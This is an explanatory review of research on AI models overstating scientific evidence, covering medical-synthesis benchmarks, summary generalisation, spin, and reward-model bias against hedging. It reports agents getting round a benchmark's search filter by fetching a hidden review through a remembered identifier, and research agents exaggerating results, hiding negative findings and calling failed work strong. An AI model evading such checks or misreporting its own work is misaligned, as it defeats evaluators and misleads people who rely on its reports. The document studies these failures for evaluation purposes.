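An assistant rarely receives the right studies in advance, so *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, SciConBench, that includes the search. An agent gets only a question and has to search the web and write a one-paragraph answer. The questions come from the stated objectives of Cochrane reviews, and the reference answers are the reviewers' published conclusions. Jung and colleagues add new reviews every month, and the benchmark had 9,214 questions by October 2026. The main experiment used 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended.

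To score a paragraph, they split both it and the reviewers' conclusion into atomic claims, which they call atomic facts. A language model then labels each fact in the assistant's answer:

- **Supported** means that the review states the fact or clearly implies it, with the same scope and certainty.
- **Contradicted** means that the fact conflicts with the review, or overstates or overgeneralises what the review found.
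- **Not supported** means that the review neither confirms nor refutes the fact.

Factual precision measures how much of the answer is correct according to the review. If an answer has *n* facts, and the review supports *s* of them and contradicts *c*, its precision is (*s*/*n*) × (1 − *c*/*n*). Factual recall is the share of facts in the reviewers' conclusion that the answer also contains. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

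Suppose an answer about exercise for back pain has ten facts. Six are supported, one is contradicted and three are neither. Its precision is the share supported times the share not contradicted, 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. If the reviewers' conclusion has eight facts and the answer covers four of them, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.52.

### Hiding the published review

An agent with a search engine could find the Cochrane review and copy its conclusion. To test whether agents can do the reviewers' work, Jung and colleagues ran them in what they call a clean room. Software removed search results that came from Cochrane's database, had "Cochrane" or the review's title in their titles, or were newer than the review. It also blocked web pages that mentioned Cochrane or the review's title.

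In a check of 150 search results and pages, the filter caught every copy of a Cochrane review but missed some indirect leaks, such as news coverage. Agents also bypassed the filter. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro used one review's identification number from memory to fetch the article from another database, until Jung and colleagues blocked this route.

OpenAI's o3-deep-research was the best system in the clean room, with an average F1 of 0.337, precision of 0.441 and recall of 0.342. The average F1 can be lower than both other averages because Jung and colleagues calculated F1 for each answer before averaging, and an answer with low precision or low recall gets a low F1.

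With the open web, the same agent scored 0.508. Every system scored lower in the clean room, by 0.020 to 0.172, which suggests that much of their success on the open web came from finding the reviewers' answer. Searching in the clean room gave the ordinary models little or no advantage over answering from memory. GPT-5.1 scored 0.332 without search tools and 0.300 with them.

An assistant that finds the Cochrane review is doing the right thing for someone who wants a reliable answer. The open-web score is therefore closer to what users get when a good review exists, and the clean-room score to what they get when nobody has written one.

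Newer models have made some progress. In September 2026, Jung and colleagues tested seven of them in the clean room on 185 reviews published since July 2025. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, and the other six scored between 0.299 and 0.324. Because the reviews were different, the rise from 0.337 to 0.411 is only a rough measure of improvement. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.312. It covered more of the reviewers' conclusions than any other model (recall 0.481), but it also had a larger share of unsupported content than any other model (precision 0.264).

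### Google and OpenEvidence

Jung and colleagues also put the 268 questions to three products that people already use: Google AI Overview, Google AI Mode and OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians. They did not hide the reviews, and they asked each product to discuss the limitations, uncertainty and contradictions in the evidence.

| Product | F1 | Answers with at least one contradicted fact | Share of all facts that were contradicted |
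|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Mode | 0.361 | 59.0% | 6.2% |
| Google AI Overview | 0.384 | 56.3% | 5.5% |
| OpenEvidence | 0.522 | 50.8% | 3.0% |

The figures in the middle column are alarming, but they depend on how long the answers are. OpenEvidence's answers had almost 30 facts each. If 3% of facts were contradicted at random, about 60% of answers with 30 facts would have at least one contradicted fact. So the products mostly wrote long answers with one or two errors, and did not get half of their answers entirely wrong. How much an error matters depends on whether it concerns a detail or the main conclusion.

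Omissions were more common. OpenEvidence left out about half of the facts in the reviewers' conclusions, and each Google product left out about two thirds.

### Where the answers go wrong

Some errors did concern the main conclusion. Gemini 3 Pro described the DASH diet, an eating plan for lowering blood pressure, as a "powerful intervention" against cardiovascular disease and cited "high-quality evidence". The Cochrane reviewers had found the diet's effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive, and rated the evidence as low to very low certainty. This is a clear example of false coherence, because the model made a definite claim where the experts found no answer. Jung and colleagues also found the opposite error, where models described evidence of high or moderate certainty as weak.

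Another of their examples is less clear. They say o3-deep-research got the direction of an effect wrong when it wrote that large trials of early open surgery for bleeding in the brain had found no significant improvement in survival or recovery. The reviewers had concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve both, but their conclusion was about clot-removal surgery in general, not just early open surgery. The agent's sentence could be true of the trials it named and still mislead a reader about the evidence as a whole.

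Jung and colleagues read the logs of 20 randomly chosen runs, which record what the model searched for and read, to find out where such errors begin. Eighteen runs had problems at the synthesis stage, when the model turned its sources into a conclusion. In some, the model presented "insufficient" or "very uncertain" evidence as showing that the treatment works, even when it had retrieved the Cochrane review itself. In others, it gave precise effect sizes that appeared in none of its sources. Six of the 20 runs had problems with finding or choosing sources, such as reading older studies when newer and better ones were available.

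Twenty logs are too few for exact percentages, and Jung and colleagues do not report how many of the 18 involved overstated certainty and how many involved invented numbers. But the finding is consistent with MedEvidence, in which models had trouble with uncertain evidence even though they did not have to search for it, so better search alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

### How much a low score proves

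The F1 of 0.411 is low partly because of how the benchmark works. Even experts find it difficult to decide whether a review supports a fact. When two doctors labelled the same 129 facts for precision, they agreed on 69% of them. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.519, usually described as moderate. They agreed more on recall, with a kappa of 0.658.

The language model's labels matched the doctors' labels about as often as the doctors' labels matched each other. After a third doctor settled the disagreements, the model's precision labels matched the final ones 83% of the time. Some of its errors came from reading words too literally. In one case, it rejected a statement about antibiotics that both doctors accepted, because the statement and the review used different terms for closely related infections.

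A true fact also counts as "not supported" if the review doesn't mention it. The labelling model saw only the review's abstract and plain-language summary, so even a fact from the body of the review could count against an answer. Most of the lost precision comes from this label. In the clean room, 48.7% of the facts from o3-deep-research were not supported and 6.3% were contradicted. Some of the unsupported facts may have been useful background and others may have been inventions, but both lower the precision score equally.

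Jung and colleagues partly answer these doubts. They scored the reviewers' own conclusions from 100 of the reviews as if an assistant had written them, and the F1 was 0.95, so high scores are possible with this method. However, the reviewers' own text is the easiest case for the labelling model, because it contains no paraphrases to misread and no true facts from elsewhere. The 0.95 also doesn't show what a second team of experts would score if they answered the same questions independently. Jung and colleagues did not test this because a Cochrane review can take more than two years. The football study, in which 29 teams drew different conclusions from the same data, suggests that a second team would also score below 0.95.

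Even with perfect labels, F1 would be a poor measure of false coherence because it also penalises omissions. The reviewers' conclusions had about ten facts on average. If an assistant wrote only "The evidence is very uncertain", and that was true, it would have perfect precision but a recall of about 0.1, for an F1 of 0.18. Its answer would be incomplete, but it would not mislead anyone about the strength of the evidence. Contradictions, meanwhile, lower the score very little. Overall, 6.3% of the facts in o3-deep-research's answers were contradicted, and the penalty for an answer with that share lowers its precision by only 6.3%.

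The clean-room results show how far the measures can diverge:

| System | F1 | Facts per answer | Answers with at least one contradicted fact | Share of all facts that were contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 0.337 | 30 | 73.1% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.300 | 53 | 80.6% | 4.5% |
| DR Tulu | 0.145 | 16 | 44.8% | 5.3% |

DR Tulu, a small open research agent, had the lowest F1 and also the fewest answers with a contradiction, largely because its answers were short. The system with the best F1 of the three in the table had the highest share of contradicted facts. That share is the closest of these measures to a measure of false coherence, because it counts overstatements but not omissions. But it also counts ordinary factual errors, and it gives a wrong detail the same weight as a claim that an unproven treatment works.

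## When do summaries claim or explain more than the studies did?

An assistant can distort evidence even when it works from a single source that nothing contradicts. In one trial, young people with type 2 diabetes took dulaglutide once a week, at one of two doses. Over 26 weeks, the drug controlled their blood sugar better than a placebo. A summary by the model LLaMA 3.3 70B called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

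The example comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, who compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. They looked for three changes that make a claim broader:

- The summary drops a quantity or a particular group, so that "60% of the patients slept better" becomes "patients sleep better".
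- The past tense becomes the present, so that "the drug reduced pain" becomes "the drug reduces pain".
- A description becomes advice, so that "the patients benefited from therapy" becomes "doctors should offer therapy".

Of 100 medical journal abstracts, 20 already made a broad claim of this sort. The table shows how many more of each model's 100 summaries did so, first with a plain request for a summary and then with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

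| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +14 | +26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | +30 | +36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | +45 | +60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | +21 | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | +69 | +73 |
| DeepSeek | +26 | +67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11 | +4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +20 | not tested |

Peters and Chin-Yee's range of 26 to 73% covers ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek. The percentages are net of summaries that narrowed the original claims. With the plain request, for example, ChatGPT-4o broadened the claims of 48 abstracts and narrowed those of three.

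Peters and Chin-Yee say that the Claude models did not show the tendency to broaden claims, because their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Altman and Bland warned against treating a non-significant difference as no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's increase of 20 just missed statistical significance and ChatGPT-4.5's increase of 21 just reached it, though the two models behaved almost identically. There is better evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened claims less than most of its rivals.

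Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim overall (odds ratio 1.90, confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have encouraged them, as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. They also tried only one wording, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with it. So the result is a reason to distrust that instruction, but it gives little evidence about more specific ones, such as "keep the past tense and say who was studied". By contrast, in *CalBrief* (2026), a small benchmark on summarising groups of research papers, an explicit policy on matching claims to the strength of the evidence made models systematically too cautious.

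Peters and Chin-Yee then compared three of the models with experts who had summarized 100 medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the experts' odds of containing a broad claim. If half of the experts' summaries had made a broad claim, that odds ratio would put the models at 83%, which is less than twice the experts' rate. The three models were GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, so the comparison does not show how Claude would have done.

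### Is a broader claim always a mistake?

In the essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the study measured changes in wording but did not check whether the broader claims were false. Abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a scientific article, and researchers routinely use the discussion section to say what their results might mean for other people and settings. Grawitch argues that readers expect a summary to include some of this interpretation, so a summary that goes further than the abstract may be serving its purpose.

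The first point is correct, and Peters and Chin-Yee say so. Some of their examples are harmless. An abstract said that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek changed "was" to "is" but kept the same group. Few readers would be misled by that change. Utrecht University, where Peters works, overlooked the distinction and overstated the study in its news item *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, which said that chatbots produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases.

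The argument about what summaries are for is weaker. The *Journal Watch* pieces are also summaries, and their writers mostly avoided broadening the claims. Grawitch fairly replies that they write for clinicians, but a patient is less likely than a clinician to notice that a summary has left out a limit. Interpreting a study is also different from misreporting its conclusion. One abstract said that a procedure for blocked leg arteries was safe and that doctors could perform it successfully. DeepSeek wrote that "the study concluded" that the procedure was safe and effective, with significant benefits. Readers of a discussion section know that the researchers are interpreting their own results, but DeepSeek's readers would think that the researchers had drawn this conclusion themselves.

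Nobody seems to have repeated the study systematically on the models of 2026, so it is unclear how far the problem persists. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the broad claims did not reliably appear, but this was, as Grawitch says, an informal check on a single article. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, which used a different kind of test, reports that GPT-5 often recognised weak or mixed evidence but frequently overstated its strength. Asked whether an operation to fix the shoulder blade helps people with muscular dystrophy use their arms, GPT-5 noted that there were no randomised trials but still answered "yes" instead of "no evidence".

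### Passing on spin

Sometimes a study's abstract already exaggerates the results, so a faithful summary of it will mislead readers. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of trials with no significant result on their main outcome. About 60% of the abstracts contained spin, which is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify.

Yun and colleagues tested 22 models on 30 cancer-trial abstracts that contained spin, and on versions that researchers had rewritten to remove it. One trial had added a new technique to the usual examination for early signs of cervical cancer. Doctors found disease in 21.8% of women with the technique and 19.9% without it, not a significant difference. The original abstract focused on women whose screening results were only mildly abnormal. In that group, the rates were 14.4% and 11.4%, and the abstract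 called the increase clinically meaningful. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit to patients at 7 out of 10 after reading the original and 3 after reading the rewritten version.

On average, spin raised the models' ratings by 3.38 points, compared with 0.71 for clinicians and cancer researchers who rated the same abstracts in an earlier study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified spin 97% of the time when asked, but even the models that were good at identifying it reacted to it more than the experts did.

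Part of the shift in ratings may be reasonable, because the rewriting changed more than the tone. For a breast cancer trial, the researchers removed some results that favoured the new treatment and added others that did not. They also replaced "at least as effective" with "not more effective", although the confidence interval ranged from a 26% lower rate of progression to a 14% higher one. A reader could sensibly be a little more hopeful after reading the original. This does not explain why the models' ratings shifted so much more than those of the experts, who read the same texts.

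The spin also seems to remain when models simplify the abstracts. The models rewrote the abstracts for a reader aged about ten, and three models then rated the treatments from these summaries. Their ratings were 2.47 to 4.32 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. No people rated the summaries, so we don't know how much they would mislead a patient.

The effect of spin on the 22 models, all now old, fell from 3.38 points to 1.14 when Yun and colleagues asked them to decide whether an abstract contained spin before rating the treatment. It fell only to 1.94 when they told the models whether there was spin. The first method helped less on 150 abstracts from other fields of medicine, though GPT-4o had written the plain versions of those, perhaps less thoroughly than a person would have.

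An assistant should also be harder to mislead if it checks a trial's main outcome before repeating the authors' conclusion. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* tested whether GPT models could tell which of 250 cancer trials had succeeded. OpenAI's o1 had an F1 score of 0.93 when it saw only the conclusions and 0.98 when it also saw the methods and results.

### Causes that nobody tested

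People who read about a surprising result often ask why it happened, but most studies don't establish the cause. Researchers could test how assistants respond by giving them random or made-up findings, asking for explanations and counting how often they say that the cause is unknown, but there is little direct evidence of this kind. The closest experiments test whether models infer a cause where the data show none, and whether their explanations fit their own data.

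Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, adapted a test that psychologists use on people. A model reads a list of 20 to 100 patients, which says whether each one took a treatment and whether each one recovered. It then rates how effective the treatment is, from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective). The usual measure of the relationship is

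ΔP = P(recovery with treatment) − P(recovery without treatment).

If 40 of 100 treated patients and 40 of 100 untreated patients recover, the difference in recovery rates, ΔP, is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. Carro and colleagues wrote 1,000 lists in which ΔP was zero. The median ratings were about 76 for GPT-4o Mini, 50 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini gave a rating of zero in about a fifth of cases, and GPT-4o Mini never did.

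Prior knowledge cannot be the main explanation for the high ratings. A model might reasonably have relied on what it already knew about real treatments, such as paracetamol for fever, but ratings were no lower for invented treatments and diseases. The scale is a bigger problem, because a list of 20 patients with equal recovery rates does not prove that a treatment is useless, and the models had no way to answer "I can't tell". As Carro and colleagues point out, models may also avoid the ends of a scale. The study had no human comparison group, and the models are old. Even so, a typical rating of 76 is hard to defend for treatments that made no difference in the data.

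An invented explanation is easy to miss in a summary because it usually sits beside true statements. Consider a trial from Peters and Chin-Yee's collection, which compared drinking caffeinated coffee with avoiding caffeine and counted early heartbeats. Suppose it measured nothing about tolerance to caffeine, and an assistant summarised it in three sentences:

| Sentence | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
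| "Drinking caffeinated coffee did not lead to significantly more early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine." | Finding | It reports what the researchers compared and what they found. |
| "Coffee is therefore unlikely to cause a large increase in early heartbeats in most people." | Interpretation | It extends the result to other people. Whether this is justified depends on who took part and how wide the confidence interval was. |
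| "This is because regular coffee drinkers build up a tolerance to caffeine." | Invention | The trial did not test this cause. |

The third sentence could be true, but the assistant wrongly presents it as a finding of the trial. It also makes the second sentence look more certain than it is, because explaining why coffee has no effect assumes that it has none. To answer the reader's question without attributing the answer to the trial, the assistant could write, "The trial did not test the reason. Tolerance to caffeine is one possibility."

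Explanations can also conflict with the data they are meant to explain. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, asked AI agents whether the arrival times of light at a detector in ice could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. The agents ran simulations and wrote reports. Three of the five that received no hints calculated the share of light that arrived in roughly the first quarter of each event. At a distance of ten metres, this share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. The agents explained that electrons produce a compact burst of light, which gives the signal a sharper start.

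The same data show the opposite. Within a billionth of a second of the first light, 37% of the muons' light had arrived, but only 17% of the electrons'. Electron events produced about eight times as much light. With that much light, a few late arrivals made the event last longer, so nearly all the rest fell within its first quarter. None of the three agents made the calculation that would have revealed the mistake.

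Eulig found a workable result with a wrong or overextended explanation in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 runs with two Gemini 2.5 models. The study shows that the problem exists but not how common it is, because it covers one physics task and Eulig alone judged the runs. It also suggests that ordinary caution is not enough, since some agents correctly said where their method would stop working but were still wrong about why it worked.

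Eulig's remedy is to turn the explanation into a prediction and test it under conditions the agent did not use to support it. One agent claimed its measure robustly distinguished the particles, but its own results at 25 metres reversed the order. This check caught four of the seven bad explanations. Catching the other three, which were about the sharper start, required someone who already knew the right quantity to calculate. Eulig designed both checks after seeing the errors, so they may do worse on new ones. A correct prediction also would not prove an explanation, because a wrong explanation can predict the right result.

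### When agents report their own experiments

An agent that runs its own experiments could check its account against the logs and data, but often doesn't. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) had agents try to improve on published AI research. One agent's training job had crashed, and the agent noticed that the log file had not changed for nearly eight hours. It suggested that the computer might be delaying the output, and kept waiting.

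Another agent wrote that its work was in a "strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the existing method's was 3,395. A third reported that its system for matching pictures with captions scored 79.0% at finding the caption and 79.3% at finding the picture. This implied that one version of the system could do both tasks well, but the two scores came from different settings, and each setting scored only 0.1% on the other task. Both scores were real, so checking them separately would not have revealed the problem. Garikaparthi and colleagues caught it and threw out the results.

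*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such problems in 800 runs, in which eight combinations of models and software each attempted 100 research tasks. In one run, an agent rebuilt a method for estimating the time on a person's body clock. Its version gave about 11:30 for every input and was right no more often than chance. The program was broken, but the agent took the result as evidence that the method depends on irregular patterns found in real biological data.

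Another agent tested ways of detecting when an object slips, using data it had generated. No method exceeded 85% accuracy, so it declared its hypothesis refuted. It asked whether its artificial data might be harder than real data and wrote, "This is plausible." It then dismissed the possibility with three arguments that did not address it, even though an earlier version of its data, with larger slips, had produced 100% accuracy. Readers might trust the conclusion more because the agent raised the objection and seemed to answer it.

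Fei and colleagues found exaggerated claims or hidden negative results in 78.1% of runs. In 82.5%, the agent identified a serious flaw in its work but did not fix it before delivery. One agent opened its abstract by claiming that its simple model for predicting a building's heating and cooling needs had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. But in its review section, the agent wrote that the network was almost certainly broken and called the finding "uninterpretable".

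These percentages are approximate because another AI agent labelled the failures. Human experts checked 50 runs, and about 85% of the failures the agent had reported matched theirs. Fei and colleagues do not give the agreement for each type of failure. The agent also found about 16 failures per run, so some may have been minor. The contrast between types of failure is more informative. Made-up results appeared in only 3 of 100 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and 36 of 100 with Qwen3.7-Max, while unsupported claims were about equally common in all eight systems. A better model may therefore make up fewer results but still overstate what its real results show.

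In the heating and cooling example, the agent had already found the flaw, which was the difficult part. Fei and colleagues suggest that software could block a report until the agent corrects either the result or the claim, but they did not test this.

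## Why do language models favour a simple, definite account?

As the heating and cooling example shows, a model can identify a flaw in its evidence and give a tidy account anyway. There are at least five possible causes, which could operate together, and each makes its own prediction:

| Possible cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The training text already overstates its findings | Models overstate even before preference training |
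| Raters find simple explanations convincing | Raters choose an answer with one cause over an equally accurate answer with several |
| Preference training penalises hedges | Reward models give an answer a lower score when it contains a hedge |
| Generation narrows towards typical answers | Answers vary less after preference training, and the opening of an answer constrains the rest |
| Short answers leave no room for qualifications | Models keep more qualifications when they can write more |

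### Tidy training text

Language models learn from papers, press releases and news stories, many of which overstate findings. A model that imitated them well would do the same, even if nothing later in its training encouraged it.

Peters and Chin-Yee found that models broaden claims that the source had qualified, so they are not simply copying the source's exaggeration. But they may have learned to imitate the way news stories describe research, where "the drug lowered blood sugar over 26 weeks" becomes "the drug works".

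A better test is to compare a model before and after preference training. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports this comparison for one kind of overstatement. The researchers gave GPT-3 and LLaMA 2 models multiple-choice questions, usually with a request to state how certain they were, and counted strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", and weakeners, such as "I'm not sure". Base models, which have had only pretraining, used more weakeners than strengtheners, but this reversed after preference training.

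Pretraining text therefore does not seem to explain the confident wording, at least in these old models. It could still explain the broad claims, because a model might hedge its quiz answers but still turn "60% of the patients" into "patients". To test this, researchers could have a base model and its preference-trained version summarise the same abstracts, and count the broad claims in each set.

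### The appeal of a single cause

People may also reward tidy explanations because they find them more convincing. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to diagnose a sick alien with two symptoms. One disease caused both symptoms, and two other diseases each caused a different one. When students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease over the other two together. This was sensible, because having one rare disease is usually more likely than having two.

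Lombrozo then told 144 other participants how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 had the disease that caused both symptoms, while 250 and 220 had the other two. If those two diseases occur independently, about 73 aliens would have both (250 × 220/750). The pair was therefore a more likely explanation than the single disease, but 61% of the people who saw these numbers still chose the single disease. Even when the pair was ten times as likely, more than a third did.

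As a group, the participants responded to the odds about as strongly as they should have, but they started out favouring the simple explanation by a factor of about 4 (confidence interval 2.3 to 6). For example, when the pair of diseases was twice as likely as the single disease, this starting point gives odds of 4 × 1/2, or 2 to 1, for the single disease. Those odds equal a probability of 67%, the same as the share of participants who chose it.

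Choosing the simple explanation also seems to have distorted people's memory of the evidence. In another experiment, participants saw the aliens' test results on a screen instead of reading totals. When the pair of diseases was twice as likely as the single disease, those who still chose the single disease later estimated that 19% of the aliens had it. Those who chose the pair estimated 8%, and the true figure was 7%.

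The preference mostly disappeared when Lombrozo did the multiplication for the participants. Once they read that about 73 aliens had both diseases, only 17% chose the single-disease explanation. The preference also depends on the problem. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, it was strong for problems like Treda's, weaker for a second kind and reversed for a third.

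If raters share this preference, they could pass it on to models by rewarding explanations with one cause. Lombrozo's results suggest that this would happen mainly when the probabilities are hard to work out, and answers about messy evidence rarely include the calculation. But none of the participants rated an AI's answers, so the link to raters is a guess. To test it directly, researchers could ask raters to choose between two equally accurate answers, one with a single cause and one with several, and then check whether a reward model trained on their choices had learned the preference.

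### How raters and reward models treat hedges

There is much more evidence about hedges. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues used an open reward model to score phrases that might begin an answer to questions such as "What is the capital of Mauritania?" Plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average, confident phrases 0.82 and hedges −1.86. The model penalised hedges heavily, but it also scored confident phrases well below plain ones.

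The data used to train the reward model showed the same pattern more weakly. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the answers raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%). Zhou, Hwang and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty. But the differences are small, and hedged answers may have been worse in other ways, since people who say they are unsure are often wrong.

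A small imbalance in a reward model's training data can produce a large bias. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), a reward model scored answers with lists higher 51% of the time. When the researchers added data that favoured lists, making up 0.7% of the total, the figure rose to 77.5%. If raters slightly dislike hedges, a reward model might likewise develop a much stronger bias against them, though this experiment tested only formatting.

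Raters may also give hedged answers lower marks even when the hedges help them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) showed participants messages from an AI that was placing puzzle pieces on a board they could not see. Participants rated the correctness of the AI's moves at 77.6 out of 100 when its messages were generic and 56.1 when they were detailed and hedged. But they accepted 78.3% of the wrong moves after generic messages and only 36.4% after detailed, hedged ones. Detail explains part of the difference, since moves with detailed but unhedged messages were rated 67.3, and participants accepted 57.1% of the wrong ones. Training the AI to maximise these ratings would have removed the more useful messages.

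Developers often use language models in place of human raters. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five such judges on whether an answer matched a reference answer. The researchers added hedges to some of the answers without changing their content. These are the results for 844 correct answers by GPT-4:

| Judge | Accepted without a hedge | Accepted with a hedge |
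|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |

GPT-4 Turbo was a partial exception, because it did not mark down these hedged answers. In a second test, judges had to choose the correct answer from a pair, and all five chose correctly less often when only the correct answer contained a hedge.

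Hedges barely affected human judges who did the first task. Their accuracy was 87.3% without hedges and 87.0% with them. This need not contradict the finding that raters dislike hedges, because these judges had a reference answer and only had to say whether the other answer matched it. Someone who compares two replies without a reference may take a hedge as a sign that the writer doesn't know the answer.

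### Newer reward models and judges

More recent reward models still penalise hedges. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four strong recent ones, along with the older one that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues had used. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers to maths and general knowledge questions. A good reward model, they argue, should rank the four possible answers in this order:

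1. correct and direct
2. correct and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and direct

All five reward models gave direct wrong answers higher scores than hedged wrong ones. They also often ranked a direct wrong answer above a hedged correct one. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

Fein and colleagues then reduced the penalty by changing the reward models' internal calculations. Before a reward model gives an answer its score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, **h**. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists separately for hedged and direct versions of the same answers. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gave them a direction **p** that represents hedging. They removed that direction from each answer by calculating

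**h**′ = **h** − (**p** · **h**)**p**.

After the change, the reward models tended to score hedged answers higher when they would otherwise have ranked the answers wrongly, and direct answers higher when they would have ranked them correctly. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. This suggests that much of the penalty was a response to the wording itself, since removing it barely affected their accuracy on other judgements.

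Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, found a smaller effect. They rewrote pairs of answers so that the better one sounded less assertive and the worse one more assertive. GPT-3.5 Turbo reversed 35.3% of the verdicts it had originally got right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 5.9%, and three other strong general models reversed between 9.0% and 11.6%. The two newest Skywork reward models reversed 6.3% and 7.0%, and the other reward models about 19% to 28%.

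Both studies tested those two Skywork models, so the different results probably come from the tests. Fein and colleagues used short answers that differed almost only in correctness and the hedge. Zhou, Huang and colleagues used full replies, which gave the judges more information. Zhou, Huang and colleagues also discarded any pair for which Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer agreed with the original human preference after the rewriting, which may have removed the pairs where tone mattered most.

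The most recent judges may be better still. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for nine biases. These judges hardly ever changed their verdict when two answers swapped places, a well-known weakness of older judges. The study did not test for a bias against hedging, so that penalty may or may not have faded too.

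A more basic limitation of most of this research is that its questions have settled answers. A hedge about the capital of Mauritania conveys only the writer's uncertainty, so a small penalty for it is reasonable. When the evidence is inconclusive, as in the mask trials, the hedge is part of the correct answer. A reward model that penalises "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott" might still give full marks to "the trials cannot settle this".

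### Vague answers and empty hedges

Reward models do not always favour precise answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared specific answers with vague ones that made many broad claims, such as "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." Reward models and machine judges chose the vague answers considerably more often than people did. The reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters on more than half of the pairs.

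This is compatible with the idea that training favours definite accounts, because the sentence about exercise makes four unqualified claims and doesn't say who benefits or how much. A model trained with such a reward would learn to leave out the limits of a study, as LLaMA 3.3 did in its summary of the dulaglutide trial. The test questions were mostly about research on language technology, so it is uncertain whether the preference extends to medical summaries.

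Some developers also penalise hedges on purpose. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, models could raise their scores by adding uncertain phrases, because a judge has trouble marking a vague claim as wrong. The method therefore allows a limited number of these phrases, with more for longer descriptions, and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each one above the limit, so five excess phrases reduce it by 39%. The limit is meant to allow occasional honest uncertainty, but the penalty depends on the number of hedges and not on whether each is justified. An accurate description of a very blurred photograph could therefore be penalised for hedges it needs.

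Exams that give no credit for "I don't know" push models in the same direction, because a guess can only help the score.

### How a majority becomes the only answer

Preference training can turn a common preference into a near-universal habit, even if the reward model is perfect. Developers usually train a model to earn high rewards without moving too far from the model they started with. A number *β* sets how strongly they discourage it from moving. In theory, the best possible result produces answer *y* with a probability proportional to

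π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*),

where π₀(*y*) is the starting model's probability of giving that answer and *r*(*y*) is its reward.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer a definite account of some messy question and 30% prefer one that reports the mess. The usual formula for turning choices into rewards gives the definite account a reward ln(70/30) higher than the other. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, training changes the odds in favour of the definite account to (70/30)^(1/*β*). The model then gives the definite account 70% of the time if *β* = 1, matching the share of raters who prefer it, and 98.6% of the time if *β* = 0.2.

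*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows mathematically that a bias in the starting model can also carry over into the trained model. In some cases, the majority answer's share of responses can approach 100% and the minority answer disappear, even when the reward model fully represents human preferences.

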